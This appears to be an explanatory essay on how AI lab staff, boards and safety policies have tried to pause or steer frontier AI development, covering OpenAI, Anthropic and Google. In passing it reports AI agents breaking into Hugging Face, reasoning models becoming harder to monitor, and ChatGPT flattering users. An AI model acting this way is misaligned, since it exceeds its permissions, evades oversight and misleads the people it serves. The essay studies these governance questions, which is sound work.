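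How far Chinese labs are behind American ones matters because a pause is useful only if people replace the weak cryptography while it lasts. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to finish moving their own systems to post-quantum standards in the first half of 2027. If American labs stopped in October 2026 and Chinese labs were 90 days behind, the Chinese labs could find the same weaknesses in January, before that work is due to finish. If they were a year behind, the two companies would be ready, but many banks, hospitals and government offices probably would not be.

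### Goldwasser's argument

The day before the companies' statement, Shafi Goldwasser, who won the Turing Award for helping to found modern cryptography, argued in Fortune against slowing the research. Her article, *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026), distinguishes caution in disclosing a discovery from slowing discovery itself. A lab that finds a flaw in a system people rely on should first tell those who can fix it, and give them time. But people trust a cipher because many capable opponents have tried and failed to break it. She also argues that nobody can assume a mathematical discovery will stay inside one country or a few companies.

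Goldwasser co-founded a company that sells encryption products, as Fortune disclosed, so she has an interest in public confidence in encryption. Her argument doesn't depend on that interest, and others without it had made a similar one. In July, Willison (2026) posted a passage arguing that there could hardly be a better time for AI to become good at breaking codes, because the world was choosing replacements for its old ones.

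The best reason to keep some of the research going is that governments are urging everyone to adopt the post-quantum standards as quickly as possible, and a flaw in them would be much cheaper to find now than after the move. A sensible compromise might be to let the labs keep attacking the new standards but hold back on the old ones. However, Altman, who accepts the government's lead, pointed out on a podcast quoted by Mowshowitz that developers have to look for attacks on a new algorithm to make it resistant, and that those attacks can probably often be used against older algorithms too.

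The New York Times described an arrangement in which a small team would work closely with the NSA. Discovery would continue, with limits only on who hears about it, which is closer to Goldwasser's position than a complete halt. But the team would be checking its own work, and the cryptographers she has in mind, at universities in many countries, could not try to prove it wrong.

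## What safety staff and researchers can stop or redirect

The NSA could halt most American research on code-breaking by calling three companies. Skilled researchers in those companies are also scarce, and some have tried to limit what their employers do. A few have had formal powers, such as a vote on the board or a written promise of compute. The rest can resign, sign a letter or speak in public. When they succeed, a lab may change which capabilities it builds, how it releases them, who may use them, or only what it says in public.

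### The promise of 20%

In July 2023 OpenAI set up its Superalignment team to work out how people could control AI systems more intelligent than themselves. Co-founder Ilya Sutskever and the researcher Jan Leike led it, and OpenAI publicly promised it 20% of "the compute we've secured to date" over the next four years. Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, cited half a dozen people who said the team never got anything close to that. OpenAI did not respond to the article.

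The wording of OpenAI's 20% compute pledge left room for very different amounts. The pledge applied to the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023, so it did not grow with the company. If OpenAI had 100 units of compute in 2023 and its total tripled every year, the pledge would still be 20% of the original 100. One person said nobody told the team whether it meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or 1% or 2% at first and most of it in the fourth year.

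| Years after the promise | OpenAI's total | Team's share if it got 20 units a year | Team's share if it got 5 units a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 20% | 5% |
| 1 | 300 | 6.7% | 1.7% |
| 2 | 900 | 2.2% | 0.6% |
| 3 | 2,700 | 0.7% | 0.2% |

On these figures, OpenAI could have kept the most generous version of its promise and still spent less than 1% of its compute on the team by 2026. The amount might have been larger than it looks, because "secured" could include chips OpenAI had ordered but not yet received. Even 5% of a frontier lab's compute would have been a great deal for a team of about 25 people in its first year. The vague wording explains how the promise could have shrunk, but not why the team got so little from the start.

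The team also asked for "flex" compute, which OpenAI hands out between its quarterly budgets, and senior managers routinely refused. According to Kahn's sources, Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, told the team about the refusals, and Mira Murati, then chief technology officer, took part in the decisions. Neither responded to Kahn. The team did publish one set of experiments, in which a weaker model supervised a stronger one, but a source said the compute shortage held up its more ambitious ideas.

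In May 2024 Sutskever and Leike both left. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products," and OpenAI broke up the team and moved its members elsewhere. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman responded by describing an approach with more testing of models under development and less theory about future ones. People can reasonably disagree about which is better research, but tests of the next model help a company release it, while research on superintelligence did not help a product team in 2024. As far as anyone has reported, the broken promise changed no model, but it limited how much OpenAI learned about controlling later ones.

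### The board and the staff

OpenAI began as a charity, and the charity's board controlled the company and could dismiss its chief executive, a much stronger formal power than a promise of chips. On 17 November 2023 the board dismissed Altman, saying that he had not been consistently candid with the directors, but gave no examples.

Within days, more than 700 of about 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to follow Altman to Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, which had offered them jobs. Sutskever had voted for the dismissal and told Altman about it, but he too signed the letter and said he regretted his part. Altman returned as chief executive after five days. Sutskever and several of the other directors who had removed him left the board.

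The directors had the legal right to remove Altman, but they couldn't make anybody stay and work for his replacement. The employees had somewhere to go and could have taken most of OpenAI's knowledge with them. Many also had money at stake, since the company was preparing a share sale that valued it at about $86 billion. Scarce staff, who are sometimes described as a check on executives, in this case protected an executive from the directors who were supposed to oversee him.

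If the board had held out, OpenAI's work would probably have moved to Microsoft with its staff. The dismissal might then have changed who built the next models, but there is little reason to think it would have stopped their development.

The failure also hurt the Superalignment team. Five of Kahn's sources said its trouble getting compute worsened after the board crisis, though another said the team had had this trouble from the beginning. Sutskever never returned to work, and the sources said nobody else on the team had enough standing to argue for its share of compute.

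Bob Peurifoy at Sandia had a narrower power. He could refuse to sign off on one new weapon at a time, and he could do this for years without threatening anyone's job. OpenAI later gave a safety committee of its board a power closer to Peurifoy's. The committee can delay the release of a model, but its chair, Zico Kolter, has declined to say whether it ever has.

### Anthropic's stopping rules

Anthropic set rules for pausing before it needed them. The first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023, ranked models by how dangerous they could be, much as biologists rank the germs they handle. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that each level came with safety and security measures meant to keep the risk acceptable. Anthropic committed to pause if its models reached a level before the matching measures were ready.

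Such a rule helps because people agree to it before a rival is ahead and a customer is waiting. But Anthropic wrote the policy and could rewrite it. In May 2025 it released Claude Opus 4 under the stricter measures of the next level, as a precaution against the model's use in making biological or chemical weapons. About a week earlier, it had narrowed that level's security standard, which no longer required protecting the model from some technically skilled employees.

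In February 2026 Anthropic removed the promise to pause. According to Firstpost, the company told Business Insider that competition had increased and that the industry lacked effective regulation. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told Time that stopping would help nobody while rivals carried on. In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) said it had learned a great deal about the policy's benefits and shortcomings over more than two years.

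Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) has sections on what the whole industry should do, a safety roadmap, regular risk reports and outside reviews of those reports. An appendix covers commitments that depend on competitors. Anthropic has since issued four more versions, the last effective from 8 July, for a total of five in less than five months. It marks the changes in each one, so outsiders can at least see what it has altered.

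Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reported that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely thought it had broken its word, and that some had stopped believing any lab's safety commitments. Anthropic justified the change by citing competition, which weakens its defence because a promise made in advance was supposed to withstand that pressure. A promise that lapses when competition increases has little value. Kaplan's argument is stronger on the effects. If Anthropic had stopped and nobody else had, the capability would have arrived a little later from a different company, perhaps a less careful one.

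The rule may have mattered most because it made Anthropic prepare. The company had its stricter safeguards ready when Opus 4 needed them, and a safety team has a good argument for staff and money when a missing safeguard will stop a launch. But Anthropic's best-known decisions to hold back a model came when the rule was not in force. It kept the first Claude from the public in 2022, before the policy existed. In April 2026, two months after dropping the rule, it limited Claude Mythos Preview to selected organisations. That decision restricted who could use the model, but Anthropic had already built it and its own staff could work with it.

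In July 2026 Anthropic said that the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment, meaning their pursuit of goals nobody intended, was low. METR, an evaluation group, published a review of that claim on 20 October. Its best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause such harm, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. METR called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that the same methods would detect a higher risk.

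METR had also seen examples that Anthropic left out of the public version, which led it to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. This is the best argument for giving outsiders such access. But METR has no power over a release. If a later model is more capable, METR's main reason for agreeing will no longer hold, and Anthropic will still decide for itself what to do.

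Anthropic may bring back a rule, though of a different kind. In a 19 October roadmap, the company said that measures against releasing dangerous models might need to be supplemented with measures on the speed of research. It plans to produce a policy framework on this by 15 January 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026).

### Google's staff and the Pentagon

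In 2018, Google employees successfully opposed the company's work on a military project, although they had no formal power over such work. Google was helping the Pentagon with Project Maven, which used AI to find people and objects in drone video. More than 4,000 employees signed a letter of protest, and about a dozen resigned. That June, Google announced that it would not renew the contract when it expired the next year, and it published principles that ruled out building AI for weapons.

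Google's Maven contract was small, about $9 million according to press reports, though the company had hoped for more. The Pentagon continued Maven with other contractors, including Palantir. The protest changed who did the work and committed Google to a public position, but the military still got the capability.

The position lasted less than seven years, until Google removed the pledge on weapons in February 2025. Demis Hassabis and his colleague James Manyika wrote that democracies should lead in AI and that companies and governments should work together on national security. In April 2026 more than 580 employees urged Sundar Pichai to refuse classified military work, but Google made a deal with the Pentagon that covered it. Staff at Google DeepMind in London then sought recognition for a union, hoping to bargain over military uses.

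The second protest involved a much smaller share of staff. Google's parent company had about 85,000 employees in early 2018, and the Maven signatories were nearly 5% of them. By 2026 it had roughly 190,000, and the 580 signatories were about 0.3%. They included senior AI researchers, who are much harder to replace than most employees, but evidently this did not make up for their small number.

Protest had also become riskier, since Google had dismissed about 50 people in 2024, by the organisers' count, after sit-ins against a cloud contract with the Israeli government. Rivals were competing for Pentagon work that many of them had avoided in 2018, and the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic had just shown that refusing the Pentagon could harm a company.

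A union could have more lasting influence than a letter, because an employer that recognises a union has to keep talking to it after the news coverage ends. But unions usually negotiate over pay and conditions, and few have won a say over which customers their employer serves.

### What the petition asked for

In July 2026 a group of OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Within about a week, staff at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and other companies had published a joint statement. *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (Stan, 2026) gives the number of early signatories, which later rose to 1,171.

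*Pacing the Frontier* (2026) asked Washington to back international work on technical and governance tools that would let the world "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development." Technical tools might include a reliable way to check whether a rival is training a large model. The signatories did not ask any government to use such tools or any lab to stop, though many news reports described the statement as a call to slow AI down.

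They reasoned that AI may soon do most AI research, which could make capabilities grow faster than people can understand or control them. Society might then need time to catch up. But no company or country wants to slow down alone, and nobody yet has a way to slow everyone down together.

The petition's signatories include people who could slow their own labs. Mark Chen and Jakub Pachocki, who divide up OpenAI's research compute, signed, and so did Dario Amodei. John Schulman, chief scientist of the start-up Thinking Machines, signed with a comment that labs should begin designing the mechanisms voluntarily, before the government gets involved. The petition is weak evidence that employees can push their bosses, because many of the bosses agreed with them.

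OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the petition from their company accounts, according to Huxiu's *OpenAI、Anthropic超1100名员工联名，要求AI刹车* (2026). Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, objected the same day, saying that preaching doom and centralising control was the greater danger. However, Meta AI's chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao, had signed the petition. Other critics suspected the leading companies of trying to change the rules in their own favour.

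The suspicion of self-interest is hard to dismiss, because a limit on frontier development would benefit whoever is ahead when it takes effect. But people who sincerely fear the race would also want a limit, and we can't tell from the petition's text which motive a signatory had. The petition changed the public position of two companies, but nobody has reported that a lab altered a training plan because of it.

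### A resignation and its audience

Jacob Coxon, who worked on pre-training at Anthropic, resigned on 8 September 2026 after three years at the company and OpenAI. He wrote on X that the two companies were racing towards self-improving AI and were "gambling with our lives." The Associated Press article *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) reported that more than 100 million people saw the posts overnight. Coxon did not respond to the agency's messages, and neither company immediately replied.

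According to *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026), Coxon argued that the labs' safety work was too weak to withstand the pressure around it, not that it was fake. Coxon said that researchers saw the hazards but carried on because they expected a competitor to move faster if they stopped. Coxon also argued that private companies should not make such a decision alone.

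Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (making AI systems pursue what people intend), agreed in public. He thought Anthropic was trying its best, but wrote that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence." He put the chance that AI kills everyone within ten years above 10%, though this is one person's estimate and no method exists for checking it. He kept his job after writing this, which suggests that Anthropic tolerates some public doubt from its senior safety staff.

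Coxon left the industry, so no rival gained a researcher, and losing one person has little effect on a company with many people who can do pre-training. The political effect was larger. Senator Bernie Sanders endorsed the warning the next day and said he would soon introduce a bill to pause AI development and ban superintelligence, though it may not pass.

### How researchers moved OpenAI's politics

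Researchers have had clearer success in influencing what their companies tell lawmakers. In *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion*, Curi (2026) reported that OpenAI staff said they had helped move the company from resisting regulation to working with several states on it. OpenAI backed a transparency bill in Illinois and, at the last moment, an independent audit bill in California. Brockman dropped plans to give another $25 million to a pro-AI political group that some researchers had criticised.

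Safety staff and researchers get their influence from the labour market. The best researchers are in very short supply, and some have had pay packages worth hundreds of millions of dollars. Most also have loose rules about what they may post. An OpenAI investor told Curi that chief executives have to prioritise safety and accept regulation to keep these researchers.

OpenAI said that the capabilities of its technology drive its policy and that internal debate is a good thing. Curi's sources also offered a less flattering explanation, that executives could see some regulation was coming and wanted to shape it. Both explanations, like the staff's own, would explain the change of position, so the change alone can't show how much the researchers contributed. Brockman's donation is better evidence, because the researchers had objected to that particular group.

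A law on audits could eventually affect what OpenAI builds if an auditor can delay a model. A person close to the Trump administration said the researchers had already "neutered" OpenAI as a leader on policy. A White House official disagreed and called the company an incredible partner.

### Three dismissals

On 1 October 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three members of its safety staff, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. A week later the three gave their side in an open letter to the company's safety committees, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*. Each also described on X the reason OpenAI had given for the dismissal.

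| Researcher | Work | Reason OpenAI gave, by the researcher's account | Researcher's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Korbak | Technical contact for METR's inquiry into the Hugging Face break-in | The way he communicated with METR | Talking to METR was his job |
| Balesni | Agreements between companies to keep models open to monitoring | He spoke too much to outside safety groups | He removed sensitive details and kept his managers informed |
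| Wang | Managing safety programmes | She opened an executive's email | IT staff had failed to remove access she once needed for recruiting, and she reported the mistake within minutes |

OpenAI said the three researchers had violated clear policies on handling sensitive information. It told NPR that they had done so more than once and that the violations went beyond work with an outside evaluator. NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) has the fullest account of the company's reply. In a memo to staff, a research leader wrote that the company does not dismiss people for raising concerns and that it strongly agreed with the researchers' recommendations. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) quoted the company as saying that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out."

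Outsiders can't settle this dispute because OpenAI has published no details, though employers often have legal reasons to keep them private. Korbak says the company gave him nothing in writing, which makes its case harder to test. Both sides could also be partly right. According to the letter, OpenAI was still developing its rules for the Hugging Face inquiry during the inquiry, so a manager might sincerely see a violation where Korbak saw normal practice.

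The three researchers also denied leaking material to The Information, which had reported on 1 September that security experts were worried about a secret technique behind the Astra model. They said the article had damaged their work. Forlini (2026) noted in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* that OpenAI did not connect the dismissals to METR or the Hugging Face incident.

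The researchers' work makes the case especially relevant to the direction of AI. Safety staff check the steps that reasoning models write out for signs of cheating or worse. Developers may be able to build models that do more of their thinking where nobody can read it. Korbak had been investigating why the reasoning of Astra-class models had become harder to monitor, and Balesni was trying to get several companies to limit designs that make monitoring impossible.

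Such a limit would let labs go on making models that reason better, but only in ways that people can inspect. A lab that accepted the limit alone might fall behind, so Balesni needed rivals to agree. Balesni said board members and senior executives had known about the work and that he had understood them to support it. Pachocki had publicly called the ability to monitor models' reasoning fragile and said it was getting worse. OpenAI can continue the effort without Balesni, but negotiators from other companies will have to start again with someone they may not know.

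The dismissals could discourage other staff even if OpenAI was right about the three researchers. Employees who don't know which conversations with METR are safe will talk to METR less. OpenAI had promised on 12 September to give independent evaluators continuing access much like an employee's, and the researchers feared it would use their dismissal as a reason to back out. The company says it remains committed.

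### Whether to train the next model

*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) draws on more than two dozen people familiar with the debates inside the two companies. It reports that many employees no longer believed their companies' strongest unreleased models could be made safe to release. By November, some wanted to keep such models inside the companies, and others wanted to stop training new ones.

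Keeping a model inside the company affects its release but not its capability. It may even speed up work on the next model if the company's researchers are using this one. The break-in at Hugging Face came from unreleased models, so a ban on release would not have prevented it. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." Anthropic said it had delayed pre-training for a recent model to improve security.

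That delay is the clearest reported case in which safety concerns changed the timing of a capability at one of these labs. The company itself reported the delay but did not say how long it was or who had argued for it. OpenAI told Mills that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Several employees at frontier labs still feared that their executives would put profit first.

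Six days after Mills's report, Amodei announced a pause. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (CyberScoop, 2026) reported that the company would use the time to build new protections, and that Amodei might extend the delay if progress was unsatisfactory by January. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reported that the pause covered general release. Anthropic can keep using the model and training its successors in the meantime.

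Amodei (2026) announced the pause in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, where he argued that the size of AI's risks depends on developers' choices, including whether they are willing, or required, to hold a model back. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, reports that Amodei's proposals for legislation include giving evaluators the same access as employees and setting a speed limit on AI that improves itself. A law could bind Anthropic in a way that its own policy did not.

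*Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic's shares rose on news of the delay, at a time when people in the AI safety community were increasingly criticising the company. Shareholders may have read the pause as a sign that the next model is very powerful, or simply judged that a six-week delay would cost little. A lab's leaders will now find it harder to tell safety staff that investors would never accept a short delay. Investors could react very differently to a year's delay while a rival's model was on sale.

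### When safety research speeds things up

An older objection is that safety researchers may advance the capabilities they worry about. The usual example is training from human feedback. In 2017 a group from OpenAI and DeepMind that included Paul Christiano, Leike and Amodei wanted to teach an AI system goals that are easy to recognise but hard to write down. They showed people pairs of short video clips and asked which was closer to the goal. A second program learned to predict those choices, and its predictions served as the reward in reinforcement learning. The group taught a simulated robot to do a backflip with about 900 comparisons, which took a person less than an hour.

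OpenAI later applied the method to language models. In tests published in 2022, people preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way to those of the ordinary GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters. ChatGPT used the same approach, and its success led to Google's emergency reorganisation and much of the spending that followed. On this view, people who wanted safer AI developed the last component needed for the product that started the race between AI companies.

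Christiano replied in a 2023 essay on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*. He thought the method mattered less to ChatGPT than critics supposed, because training on well-written example answers works nearly as well. He also thought that holding it back would have left an obvious improvement for someone to make later, perhaps suddenly and with stronger models, and that researchers needed experience with the method to find where it fails. It failed, for example, when ChatGPT learned to flatter its users.

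OpenAI's own results give some support to Christiano's reply that chatbots would have arrived soon without his work on human feedback. In the 2022 tests, training on example answers alone produced much of the improvement, and human feedback added more. Google and Anthropic also had their own chatbots by the time ChatGPT appeared. Christiano had led the work and had an obvious interest in its reputation, but companies wanted models that follow instructions, and their researchers would have had good reason to look for such a method themselves. Safety researchers probably brought chatbots forward by months, though nobody can measure the effect.

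The objection is much weaker against work such as METR's reviews, which do not make models more useful. But such work also depends on goodwill or a promise. Leike helped develop a method that labs adopted because it improved their products, and later led a team that could not get the chips OpenAI had publicly promised it.
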